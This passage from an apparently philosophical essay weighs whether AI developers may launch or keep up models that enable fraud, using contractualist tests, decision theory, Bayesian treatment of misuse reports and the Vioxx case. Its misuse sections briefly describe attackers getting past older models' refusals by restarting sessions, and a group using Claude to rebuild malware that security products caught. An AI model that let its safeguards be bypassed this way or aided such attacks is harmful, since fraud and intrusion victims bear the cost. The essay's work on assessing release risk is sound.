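The developer must withdraw the model or find some other way to protect the ten. Users who have built their work around the model might lose more than 1 if it were withdrawn, but they would have to lose 10,000 before their complaints matched those of the ten.

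The launch still passes, because the test applies to it as of the time the developer launched. The developer didn't know about these ten people then, though a critic may well be right that it would never have launched if it had. Under this test, the developer has a new decision to make after the investigators' report, but the report doesn't change whether the original launch was acceptable.

This changes if the launch foreseeably committed the developer to continuing. Suppose it signed a contract at launch to keep the model running for five years whatever it learned, and expected investigators to identify the victims within one. Signing that contract was itself an action, and the developer knew that it was binding itself to do something it would be unable to justify. The ten can object to the launch on those terms. (They can object to the continuation as well, since companies can usually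 break a contract if they are willing to pay for it.)

A developer that only privately intended to ignore the investigators might still have launched permissibly, if Scanlon is right that a doctor's hope of an inheritance does not make it wrong to give a patient a drug. But people would have good reason to think less of the developer.

Steuwer accepts the decomposition test but counts a victim's complaint in full once something has determined who the victim will be, though nobody may learn the name until much later. If criminals choose their targets at random in April, the launch passes the test, but the developer must act as soon as it has reason to believe they have chosen, even if it doesn't know whom.

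### A policy that is better for everyone

Requiring a policy to pass a test at every step can rule out one that would save lives. Steuwer discusses a story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth, about an Allied air base in the South Pacific during the Second World War. Pilots there had only a one in four chance of surviving their missions. If half the planes carried extra bombs, and so had too little fuel to return, the other half would not need to fly. Choosing by lot who would fly would have raised every pilot's chance of survival to one in two, but the base rejected the plan.

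Steuwer thinks the base was right, because after the draw the commanders would be sending particular pilots to certain death. But if people's complaints depend on what they stand to lose, the order doesn't obviously fail the decomposition test. Suppose the base would otherwise go back to ordinary missions. A pilot who lost the draw would then regain a 25% chance of survival, while a pilot who won it would drop from a 100% chance to 25%, so the winners would lose more than the losers would gain. Steuwer's verdict therefore seems to require a special objection to dooming people, in addition to an objection to what they lose.

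Nir Eyal has suggested a different explanation, that the commanders would be killing the pilots under the plan, whereas the enemy kills them on ordinary missions. Steuwer replies that the plan would be just as bad if saboteurs had left some planes short of fuel and the commanders let those planes fly on instead of calling them back.

The case also shows how much the test's result can depend on what people don't know. In another version, all the pilots take off, and neither they nor their commanders know which planes carry the heavy load. As far as anyone can tell, each pilot then has a 50% chance of survival, so Frick's view may permit the order. Steuwer finds this version no better than the original, because it is already settled which pilots will die.

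A government could exploit a related loophole by building a machine that picks ten people by a truly random process and experiments on them without further help. Officials would only have to switch it on, and at that moment everyone would have good prospects. Judged only by people's chances of benefit and harm, the machine passes both Frick's version of the test and Steuwer's. Contractualists can still object to it, because they allow people to complain about how a rule treats them as well as about the burdens it places on them. The machine uses its subjects' bodies to produce treatments for everyone else. Fraud victims are not used in this way, since a model's users would benefit just as much if nobody were defrauded. The loophole still matters for an open-weight release, because the developer takes few later actions that anyone could judge.

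A longer-running model brings out the conflict with the ex ante Pareto principle, which tells people to choose whatever gives everyone the best prospects. Suppose each of the million users must spend 2 units of effort learning to use the model, which then brings each of them 1 unit a year for five years. The ten frauds would happen after the first year. If the model stays up throughout, each person's prospects at launch are

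5 − 2 − 0.1 = +2.9.

But suppose everyone also knows that investigators will identify the ten at the end of the first year, and that only withdrawal can protect them. The developer will then have to withdraw the model, because each of the ten would lose 10,000 if it stayed up and nobody else would lose more than 4 if it were withdrawn. Every user will have given up 2 units to gain 1. A developer that foresees this should not launch, so everyone misses out on a policy with prospects of +2.9.

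Before the launch, all one million people would have reason to ask the developer to cancel the investigation. This is an awkward implication for a moral theory, because the investigation would save the ten. Frick doesn't excuse people who refuse to make cheap inquiries, so he would presumably require the developer to go ahead with a cheap one. But then he has to accept that the policy that is best for everyone in advance can be one that nobody is permitted to carry out.

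### The sealed envelope

Suppose that at the end of the first year the investigators give the developer a sealed envelope containing the ten names. On the ex ante view, the developer may keep the model up before opening the envelope, because each user's remaining benefit of 4 outweighs a risk worth 0.1. After opening it, the developer must withdraw the model. The developer knows beforehand that it will have to do this whichever names are inside.

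This violates the *sure-thing principle*, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. Savage described a businessman who is considering buying a property and thinks the next presidential election might matter. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy without waiting for the result. By the same reasoning, if the developer would withdraw the model whichever ten people were named, it should do so while the envelope is still sealed.

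Someone is *dynamically consistent* if they carry out their plans unless something happens that the plans did not allow for. A developer who holds the ex ante view is not, because it will want to abandon its plan when it learns something it fully expected to learn. Two rival views avoid this inconsistency. A utilitarian would weigh a remaining benefit of 4 million units against a total harm of 100,000 and keep the model up whether or not the envelope was open. An ex post contractualist who knew that there were ten victims would count each one's complaint as 10,000 from the start and withdraw the model in both cases.

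Violating the principle is not always foolish, though. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) retell an example from the economist Mark Machina about a mother with two children, Abby and Ben, and one treat that she can't divide. She would rather toss a coin than just give the treat to either child. That already breaks the sure-thing principle, because she thinks neither result of the toss is better than giving the treat directly. Most parents would sympathise. When Abby wins the toss, Ben points out that by his mother's own standards another toss would be better than giving Abby the treat, but she tells him that he has had his chance.

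She is consistent over time because she takes into account that Ben has already had a chance. Could the developer likewise tell the ten people named in the envelope that they have already had theirs?

Rüger describes a case in which that answer seems right. Doctors can give a million children either of two vaccines. Each vaccine will fail for a different group of a thousand children because of their genes, and nobody knows which children are in either group. The doctors pick one vaccine at random. Before they give it to anyone, they learn the names of the thousand children it won't save. Rüger thinks they should not switch, because switching would only be an unnecessary second lottery that favours these thousand children over a thousand others.

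The ex ante view seems to require the switch. If the doctors keep the first vaccine, each named child is certain to die. If they change to the other one and the groups don't overlap, those children will live, and every other child will face a risk of

1,000 ÷ 999,000 ≈ 0.1%.

No one else has a complaint nearly as strong as a named child's, yet a thousand children die whichever of the two vaccines the doctors use. If a third vaccine existed and the doctors then learned who would die with the second, they would have to switch again, and this could continue for as long as there were new vaccines and new lists of who would die.

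Rüger's objection is convincing, but it doesn't show that the developer may leave the model up. A second lottery between vaccines would pass the same burden to other children, just as another toss would take the treat from Abby. Withdrawing the model lets ten people keep everything they own, and the other users lose only 4 units each, which is not a comparable burden. "You had your chance" is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to swap places with the winner, but the ten people could be spared with little loss to anyone else, so it is a poor answer to them.

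### Keeping to a plan made for good reasons

Some philosophers think that people who keep abandoning good plans have misunderstood what a plan is for. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen distinguished three ways to choose when one knows one's preferences will change. A *myopic* chooser picks the plan that looks best now without considering whether they will carry it out. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts the change and considers only plans they will still follow after it. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it, treating the earlier decision as a reason to act.

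A developer of the five-year model could choose in any of these ways:

| Developer | What it does | Each person's prospects at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Launches, then withdraws after a year | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Does not launch | 0 |
| Resolute | Launches and keeps the model up for five years | +2.9 |

McClennen argued that resolute choosers are rational partly because they do better by their own standards. Here the resolute developer gives every user the best prospects by allowing the ruin of ten people it could name.

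David Gauthier accepted that a good plan can give someone reason to do what would otherwise look unwise, but he came to think that not every such plan should be carried out. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he compared following a plan with how things would have gone if the person had never adopted it. In an example from David Hume, two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and one helps the other in exchange for a promise of help the following week. If receiving help is worth 3 and giving it subtracts 1, the farmer who has already been helped would do best to stay home in the second week and keep all 3. Gauthier thought this farmer should still keep the promise, because a net gain of 2 is better than the 0 he would have had without the deal.

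A failed threat is different. Suppose the farmer threatens to block a shared stream, which would harm both farms, and the neighbour ignores the threat. Carrying it out would leave the farmer worse off than if the threat had never been made. Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out some threats of this kind, but he now concluded that doing so would be irrational. On his revised view, each step of a plan must still be worth taking when its time comes, compared with never having adopted the plan.

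Michael Bratman objected that this is the wrong comparison. By the second week, the deal is already made and the farmer can only choose whether to help, so it is hard to see why a life without the deal should still matter. Gauthier could answer that someone who thinks like Bratman's farmer will get fewer offers of help. That shows it is useful to be someone who keeps to plans, but he and Bratman disagreed about whether it makes each act of keeping to them rational.

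McClennen and Gauthier were mainly concerned with what is rational for an agent with its own aims. Their arguments might show that a developer can rationally keep its model available, but they don't yet show that it can justify doing so to the ten. A contractualist could adapt Gauthier's condition by applying it to each affected person separately, so that the plan must not leave anyone worse off than they would have been without it.

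On that version, continuing the release is wrong, because the ten would have been better off if the model had never existed. The medical experiments are wrong for the same reason. If the condition requires only that people be no worse off, it also supports Rüger's verdict about the vaccines. Without a vaccine the virus would have killed every child, so the thousand named children lose nothing compared with having no programme.

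But the comparison is too lenient to replace the decomposition test. A surgeon who saves a patient's life and then steals a kidney leaves the patient better off than if they had never met, yet the patient can still object to the theft. Similarly, if a developer's model had helped one of the ten earn a fortune and criminals then tried to steal that person's savings, the developer could not justify its decision by pointing to the fortune alone.

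### Twenty lottery tickets

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people behave more like Machina's mother or like someone who keeps tossing the coin. In their laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, participants divided lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya. A computer had already divided ten of the 20 tickets, often unevenly, and the participant divided the other ten. The researchers then drew one ticket, and the family holding it received $10 through the charity GiveDirectly. Participants could not tell which family was more deserving and had nothing to gain themselves.

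Suppose the computer has given eight tickets to family A and two to family B. Most participants evened things up by giving two of their own tickets to A and eight to B, so that each family had a 50% chance. The researchers then sometimes revealed that the winning ticket was one of the participant's ten, without saying which, and unexpectedly allowed changes. Many participants now gave each family five. They were still trying to be fair, but family A's overall chance of winning had become

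(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 65%.

This switch was by far the most common pattern in the four main groups, which had 239 participants altogether. In 44.3% of the cases in which they could revise, people first evened out the overall chances and then divided their own tickets equally. They chose the even overall chances and stuck to them, as Machina's mother would, in only 17.2%. Experience with both kinds of choice made little difference. The pattern also wasn't just carelessness, since participants in a separate group refused nearly half the time when offered an extra $5 for the winning family in return for giving all ten of their tickets to the family they had favoured less.

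One explanation is that people are inconsistent and would stop themselves if they could. Another is that they follow a simple rule, such as "even out whatever chance has left uneven", and apply it afresh each time. To test these explanations, the researchers let 72 participants give up the option to revise their later choices. Participants chose to give it up 40.6% of the time, chose to keep it 30.2% of the time, and otherwise said they didn't care.

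This supports the first explanation less than it first appears to, because the people who gave up the opportunity were mostly not the ones who needed restraining. Participants who had switched at both chances in earlier rounds chose to keep the opportunity more than half the time and gave it up only 17% of the time. Those who had never revised anything gave it up more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid entering the same numbers twice.

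The researchers also asked 46 people to decide in advance what should happen if the winning ticket turned out to be one of theirs. Of these plans, 57% divided the participant's tickets equally, and only 16% kept the overall chances even. Someone who cared only about the overall chances would have left the tickets alone. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people apply a simple moral rule and don't see themselves as changing their minds. When participants explained a revision, some wrote that they had used the same reasoning as before, and none mentioned the tension between the two choices.

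This suggests that people naturally judge each step by what is known at the time. It doesn't show that they are right to do so, since the participants may not have noticed how their revisions changed the overall chances. The lottery also resembles Rüger's vaccines more than it resembles a release, because one family had to go without the money whatever anyone did. If anything, the results suggest that many people would favor a second lottery more than Rüger does.

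### Writing the withdrawal into the plan

Like the participants who planned their revisions in advance, a developer can plan to keep its model up for five years unless certain evidence emerges, and state at launch what that evidence would be. If it later withdraws the model because that evidence has emerged, it is carrying out its plan rather than changing its mind.

For the five-year model, such a condition could look like this. At the end of the first year, each user would lose 4 units if the model disappeared. Someone whose risk of ruin is greater than 1 in 2,500 has a complaint worth more than that, because

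10,000 ÷ 2,500 = 4.

If ten people will be ruined, the risk reaches this level when investigators can narrow the victims down to a group of 25,000. So the developer could promise to withdraw the model if evidence after the first year pointed to a smaller group that the developer had no other way to protect. The promise should become stricter as time passes. With only one year of benefit left, users would lose 1 unit each, so the threshold would rise from 25,000 to 100,000.

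This kind of plan passes the decomposition test, because the developer stops when continuing would no longer be justifiable to someone. It should also satisfy McClennen, since a developer can resolutely follow a plan that includes stopping. Nor does the developer need to be embarrassed when it opens the envelope, because it has already said what it will do then.

It does not satisfy the ex ante Pareto principle, however. Let *q* be the chance that investigators identify the ten in time and that the developer has to withdraw the model. Each person's prospects at launch are then

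(1 − *q*) × 2.9 + *q* × (−1) = 2.9 − 3.9*q*.

If *q* is one half, everyone can expect to gain 0.95, and the launch is worthwhile as long as *q* is below about 74%. But a plan to ignore the investigators would give everyone an expected gain of 2.9 whatever *q* is, so someone who cares only about prospects at launch will always prefer it. An ex post contractualist will be dissatisfied for the opposite reason, because if *q* is one half, there is still an even chance that nobody identifies the ten in time and they lose everything.

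In practice the conflict may often be milder than in this example, because finding out who is in danger usually makes it easier to protect them. If the developer or the banks could secure the ten accounts at almost no cost, the model could stay available, and each person's prospects would rise to 5 − 2 = +3. Everyone would then have reason to fund the investigation rather than cancel it. A sensible plan would therefore require the developer to try protecting the people at risk before withdrawing the model from everyone.

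A condition written at launch can also prove badly designed. If criminals have switched to another company's model by the time the condition applies, withdrawal may hurt users and protect nobody. The developer could avoid this by basing the condition on the harm that withdrawal would prevent as well as the number of frauds. But it shouldn't give itself a general right to reconsider, because after launch it will have customers to keep and may find reasons to think the condition was too strict. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no such condition in their frameworks.

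When a developer promises to withdraw a model, the evidence that would trigger the withdrawal matters as much as the promise. A developer that agreed to withdraw its model only when it had a list of future victims would hardly ever have to do so, because fraud investigators usually learn the victims' names after the money is gone.

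## What later evidence of misuse shows about the launch and about the risk now

Much of the evidence that developers receive after a launch concerns people who have already lost their money. A bank notices a pattern in its customers' complaints, or the developer's own staff trace a group of accounts to a gang. A misuse report like this can reveal three different things about a release:

1. A known risk came true. The developer identified the danger before launch, estimated it reasonably and accepted it.
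2. The developer missed a risk that reasonable testing would have found.
3. The world has changed since launch, for example because criminals have better tools.

Under an evidence-relative standard, only a missed risk counts against the launch, and only if finding it would have changed the decision. Any of the three can be a reason to restrict the model now.

Suppose swindlers are using the model to write messages that seem to come from a bank. If the developer described this danger in its launch records and estimated it sensibly, a known risk has come true. If the developer didn't record the danger and a tester could have produced the messages in an afternoon, the developer overlooked it. If the fraud became practical only in the spring, when someone published a program that lets one swindler run a thousand conversations at once, circumstances have changed since the launch.

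Writing a risk down doesn't make the estimate reasonable. If the test results supported a 10% chance that the model was high-risk and the developer wrote 2%, it missed most of the risk. At 10%, the expected value of a year's availability in the running example would have been

10 − (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 200) = −10.9,

so it should not have launched.

A developer that kept a copy of the launch version can often find out which kind of evidence it has. It can give that version to new testers and limit them to methods that were public at the time. If they soon reproduce the fraud, reasonable testing before launch would probably have found it. The testers should get the same general instructions as the original team, because people who know what they are looking for will find it faster. Hindsight already makes harm seem easier to foresee than it was.

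Changes after launch do not always excuse a developer's mistaken risk estimate, because some changes are predictable. People build better tools for any popular model, which is one reason OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound. A developer that assumed in its estimate that criminals would learn nothing new after launch has missed a risk, even if it could not have predicted which tool they would use.

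### From 2% to 20%

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a report should make to the developer's estimate. Suppose a serious misuse report within the first year has a 5% chance if the model is low-risk and a 60% chance if it is high-risk. Out of 1,000 launches like this one, the developer would expect:

| Type of model | Launches | Launches followed by a serious report |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 980 | 49 |
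| High-risk | 20 | 12 |

There would be 61 launches with reports, and 12 of them would involve high-risk models. Once a report arrives, the chance that the model is high-risk is therefore

(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.012 ÷ 0.061 ≈ 20%.

Using the unrounded figure of 19.7%, another year of availability is worth

10 − (0.803 × 1 + 0.197 × 200) ≈ −30.

A developer that goes by expected value should now withdraw the model or restrict it heavily, even though the model is still probably low-risk, with odds of about four to one. Similarly, the sensible choice for Jackson's doctor was not the one most likely to turn out best.

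The launch is still worth +5.02 on the evidence the developer had, and that figure already allowed for reports of this kind. At launch there was a 6.1% chance of a serious report in the first year, after which the model would look worth about −30 a year. There was a 93.9% chance of no such report, in which case the chance of high risk would fall to about 0.9% and the model would look worth about +7.3. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

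0.061 × (−30.15) + 0.939 × 7.30 ≈ +5.02.

So a developer that receives a report learns that it is in one of the bad 6.1% of cases, but this doesn't show that its calculation was wrong.

Contractualists will not accept the sum, but the report matters to them too. The expected harm from another year has risen from 4.98 units to about 40. On the ex ante view, if the risk is spread evenly, each person's complaint is about eight times as strong as at launch and may now outweigh what any user would lose.

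The calculation treats "high-risk" as a fact about the model that was already settled at launch. If the report reveals a change in the world, the developer should revise its estimates of harm as well as the 2%, or instead of it. Suppose a new tool makes fraud so much easier that even a low-risk model now causes 7 units of misuse harm a year instead of 1. With the chance of high risk still at 2%, another year is worth

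10 − (0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 200) = −0.86.

The developer learned nothing new about its model here, yet leaving it up has become a bad bet.

### What makes a report strong or weak evidence

The report was strong evidence because it was 12 times as likely to come from a high-risk model as from a low-risk one. For a real report, the developer has to estimate this ratio.

The first difficulty is that the fraud might have happened anyway. Criminals were writing to people while posing as their banks long before language models existed, and a criminal who used this model may have had others available. If frauds of the reported kind are common whichever model is on the market, the chance of receiving a report might be 50% with a low-risk model and 60% with a high-risk one. A report then raises the chance that the model is high-risk only from 2% to 2.4%, and another year is still worth about +4.2. A developer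 would learn more from evidence that the criminals had tried other models and failed, or that they made less money after losing access to this one.

Whether misuse gets reported also depends on how closely people look for it. Suppose the developer hires a large team of investigators, who would find something serious in 40% of low-risk models and 95% of high-risk ones. A report from this team raises the chance of high risk to only 4.6%, compared with 20% when nobody was looking hard. If the team finds nothing, that is much stronger evidence of low risk than silence from a developer with no investigators. Comparing companies by the number of misuse cases they publish can therefore mislead, since the company with the longest list may have the best investigators. Such comparisons also give companies a reason not to hire investigators.

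Several reports may amount to only one piece of evidence. Two independent reports of the original kind would raise the chance of high risk to about 75%. But if the second report is a newspaper's account of the same fraud, the chance should stay at about 20%.

Benefits seldom produce reports. Someone who loses their savings to a scam may tell the police, but someone who avoids one by asking the model about a suspicious message has no loss to report. A developer that counts only the reports it receives will therefore underestimate the benefits, but this is only a limited defence of keeping the model available. With an expected harm of about 40 units, the benefits would have to be four times the original estimate for another year to break even.

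These judgments are easier to make fairly before any misuse has been reported. At launch, a developer could write down how likely it thinks each kind of report would be if the model were low-risk and if it were high-risk. Otherwise, its staff will choose these estimates while hoping the model can stay available, and its critics will choose them after reading about the victims.

The absence of reports of misuse is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have led to some. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for waiting until the first visible harm before trying to restrict open-weight models, because governments respond readily to small disasters and hardly ever to predictions. It predicts that criminal hacking will cause visible harm long before the damage becomes unbearable. The essay acknowledges that the argument is weaker for bioterrorism, where attacks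 are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no small attack before a very large one. In that case, a developer could learn almost nothing about the risk from a year without reported attacks.

### Misuse reports from the developers

Some developers publish accounts of the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud through a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic considers the speed, scale and depth of each operation to try to estimate *uplift*, its term for how much more harm people did with AI than they would have done without it.

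In one case, a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used Claude, Anthropic's model, to check whether security products were detecting its malware and to rebuild any program they caught. Spies previously did this by hand, so Claude probably sped up the operation rather than making it possible. In another, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media organisations and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic says such campaigns would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier.

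The activist's case is better evidence that AI added to the harm. But investigators still had to judge the uplift without a similar activist working without Claude for comparison. Their estimate also doesn't show what Claude added beyond other models, which is what marginal risk measures.

Connecting such cases to a particular release is even harder. Anthropic says the misuse involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but each name covers several versions released at different times. To show that one launch was a mistake, a critic would need to know which version the criminals used and whether an older one would have worked just as well. Anthropic, which has the records, can find this out far more easily than an outsider can.

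The company also chose its most notable and novel cases, which it says aren't typical, so nobody could use them to estimate the chance of misuse. Another analysis by Anthropic uses a broader sample of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. But that sample includes only accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators caught, and the people who escaped notice may have been more skilled. For a month, the activist used stolen API keys (the credentials that let a customer's programs use the model), which mixed the activist's traffic with that of the keys' real owners.

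Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, and attributes this to safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. That explanation is plausible, but criminals may also have had less time with those models or found them too expensive, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

OpenAI's reports illustrate how hard it is to isolate one model's contribution to misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work more efficient and error-free, and a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) adds that the people OpenAI investigated typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and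 may use different models at different stages. Withdrawing one model might have prevented a fraud that needed three, but it would have achieved very little if the criminals could have replaced each model within an hour.

Misuse can also do less harm than the effort behind it suggests. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes an elaborate operation built around a self-described expert community in Israel. The operation appears to have reached relatively small audiences. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports on a Russian front organisation in Latin America. Much of what it published was apparently original research by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for.

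These publications are most useful for identifying methods of misuse. Once a developer has described how a gang got past its safeguards, anyone with access to an old model can test whether the same method would have worked at launch. The publications are much less useful for estimating how common misuse is or how much of it a given release caused.

### A marked rise since September

Government agencies see attacks on many organisations, whichever company's model the attackers used. On 24 November 2026, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. The NCSC statement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that direct an AI model through the stages of an attack. Developers originally wrote them to help security teams test their own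 organisations' defences.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the officials said none of the weaknesses was new and the frameworks gave typical attackers no new capabilities. The frameworks had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, helped by "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Organisations could have prevented nearly all of the attacks by following good security practice.

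This evidence mainly shows that the world has changed since the launch. A model released in 2025 might have been of little use to an attacker who had to direct every step, but much more useful to one with a framework that directs the model. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, says that many attackers get by with older models (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

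But Loui also says that the older models' safeguards are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who gets a refusal can start a new session and try again. A developer could have discovered this by testing the model before launch. So the same attack may involve both a change in the world, for which the developer isn't to blame, and a weakness it should have found. Whether the launch was wrong would then depend on how much harm the developer could have expected from the weakness at launch, before the frameworks spread.

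The NCSC's statement gives any developer of a cheap, capable open model a reason to raise its estimate of future harm, but it doesn't show how much any one model contributed to the rise. If attackers can easily replace one open model with another, OpenAI's warning about a long series of small steps applies.

The timing of the evidence is also a good reason not to judge earlier launches by what is known now. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. A developer that released a model in early October could have known that officials were worried about such a rise, but probably not that it had begun.

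According to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), most of the 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed reported dramatic increases in breaches in October. Sygnia's figures had tripled in a year, and Cisco's were more than double its average for 2026. However, Sophos and Huntress had no more incidents than in the previous October, and Rapid7's total rose by 41% while its number of severe incidents stayed level.

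Those firms count only the cases that reach them, and a frightened company may call in investigators over something it would have ignored a year ago. GuidePoint Security's fivefold increase, for example, was in calls from regular customers. But fear alone is unlikely to explain so many large increases at once. The figures are decent evidence that the risk has grown, but very weak evidence about whether any developer should have withheld a particular model.

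### Vioxx

Drug regulators have faced the same questions for much longer and with better data. Merck's painkiller Vioxx is a useful case because people often treat its approval and its continued sale as a single scandal.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx on 20 May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding, and Merck designed Vioxx to avoid this. At approval, safety data from about 5,000 patients who had taken the drug showed no increase in heart attacks. The one theoretical concern came from research funded by Merck, which had found that Vioxx lowered the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that helps prevent blood clots.

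The first serious warning came in March 2000, when Merck received the results of a trial called VIGOR. It compared a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx was much easier on the stomach, with 56 patients suffering ulcers, bleeding or similar problems compared with 121 on naproxen. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. (The article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November left out three of the 20. The journal's editors later criticised the omission, and the authors replied that those heart attacks had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis.)

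VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could mean either that Vioxx was causing heart attacks or that naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. Merck favoured the second explanation. But if Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen would have had to prevent about 16 heart attacks out of 20, or 80%, which is far more than aspirin prevents. Chance might explain part of the difference, because the numbers were small, but the result was still considerably more likely if Vioxx was dangerous than if it was not.

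Merck kept selling Vioxx. FDA advisers discussed the trial in February 2001, and in April 2002 the agency added information about heart risks to the label. The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps. In it, 2,586 people took either Vioxx or a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots affected 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients a year. That is about seven extra events a year for every 1,000 people taking the drug. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004.

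| Decision | Main evidence about the heart at the time | Was it defensible? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, May 1999 | No increase among about 5,000 patients; a theoretical concern about clotting | Probably, though a longer heart study might have been worthwhile |
| Continued sale after March 2000 | 20 heart attacks on Vioxx, four on naproxen | Much harder to defend without urgent further study |
| Withdrawal, September 2004 | 46 clotting events on Vioxx, 26 on placebo | Yes, although some experts thought a restricted return acceptable |

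The 2004 result doesn't show that the approval was wrong. Short trials could easily miss seven extra events per 1,000 patients a year, and delaying approval to run a long trial would have left other people with bleeding stomachs. The best argument against the approval relies on the prostacyclin research, because Merck and the FDA could have known about it in 1999.

Critics of the continued sale have a stronger case. In a 2004 *Lancet* paper, Peter Jüni and colleagues combined the trials of Vioxx in the order their results became available. They found that by the end of 2000, with 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, the drug already appeared to more than double the risk of a heart attack. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn it several years earlier, which Merck disputed. Even someone who thinks withdrawal would have been premature can ask why Merck learned the size of the danger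 from a study of polyps instead of quickly running a large trial designed to measure it.

Even after APPROVe, experts disagreed about what to do next. In February 2005, FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market under restrictions, though Merck never brought it back. The advisers' reason was that some patients might reasonably accept the risk to get a drug that was easier on the stomach.

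An AI developer will rarely get evidence as clear as APPROVe's. Merck could compare people who took Vioxx with similar people who took a placebo, but a developer can't give its model to one group of scammers and withhold it from a similar group. Misuse may also harm people who never used the model, whereas Vioxx patients could weigh the risk of a heart attack against their own pain. Without a controlled trial, developers are likely to remain in Merck's position in 2000, with a worrying result and a convenient alternative explanation. They should work out how well each explanation predicts the evidence and pay for the study that would distinguish between them.

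### Three bad releases out of twenty

A developer can say after every disaster that it took a reasonable risk and was unlucky. That may be true the first time, but it becomes harder to believe with each disaster.

Outcomes can be legitimate evidence about a launch decision, despite the experiments on outcome bias. Unlike the participants in Baron and Hershey's study, outsiders seldom know everything the decision maker knew. If a model that a developer called safe turns out to be dangerous, it is more likely that the developer's tests were poor or that its managers ignored the results.

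The strength of this evidence depends on the whole record. Suppose a developer has released 20 models and said each time that there was a 2% chance that the model was high-risk. Compare a sound process, in which 2% is accurate, with a poor one, in which the true chance is 10%:

| High-risk models among 20 releases | Chance if the process is sound | Chance if the process is poor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 12.2% |
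| One | 27.2% | 27.0% |
| Two | 5.3% | 28.5% |
| Three | 0.6% | 19.0% |

A single high-risk model is almost exactly as likely under a good process as under a poor one, so one such model alone doesn't support criticism of the process. Three high-risk models are about 29 times as likely under a poor process as under a good one. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the process was poor should raise that to about 77% after seeing three.

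The calculation assumes that the releases fail independently, which they may not. If the developer used the same flawed fraud test for all 20 models, three failures might have a single cause and might be weak evidence of how the developer handles other risks. Critics can also pick out an unlucky company after the fact. If 50 developers with sound processes each released 20 models, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one developer had three or more high-risk models.

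Whether an earlier launch was wrong depends on what was wrong with the process and whether the developer could have known about it at the time, so a bad record alone doesn't settle the question. But the developer has that record when it decides on the next release, and after three failures it can no longer reasonably estimate the risk at 2%. Allowing for the remaining chance that the developer was only unlucky, the estimate for model 21 should be about 8%, which would make a year's availability worth about −7. If model 21 proves to be high-risk after the developer releases it without improving its tests, the developer can't blame bad luck.

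Few developers have released 20 comparable models, and no developer should wait for several catastrophes to learn that its process is poor. It can learn sooner by scoring smaller predictions. At launch, it might forecast what share of fraudulent requests will get past its safeguards, how many accounts it will have to ban and how soon testers will find a serious weakness. If it makes 40 such forecasts with 90% confidence, about four should be wrong. If 15 are wrong, its managers have good reason to distrust the 2% estimate as well, even if nobody has lost any savings yet.

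## Whether the release can still be undone

A developer that comes to distrust its estimates of a model's risk can withdraw the model only while it still controls it. In a hosted release, the model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can stop providing it as soon as it learns of a fault. Once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. It can warn users or offer a repaired version, but someone who uses the model for fraud has no reason to want its safeguards repaired.

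A company that hosts a model can't claim that its part ended at launch, because it pays for the servers and could switch them off, even if it does nothing in particular when they answer a request. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog makes a similar point about American export law, where each output of a hosted model is clearly released to a user, whether or not the model itself is.

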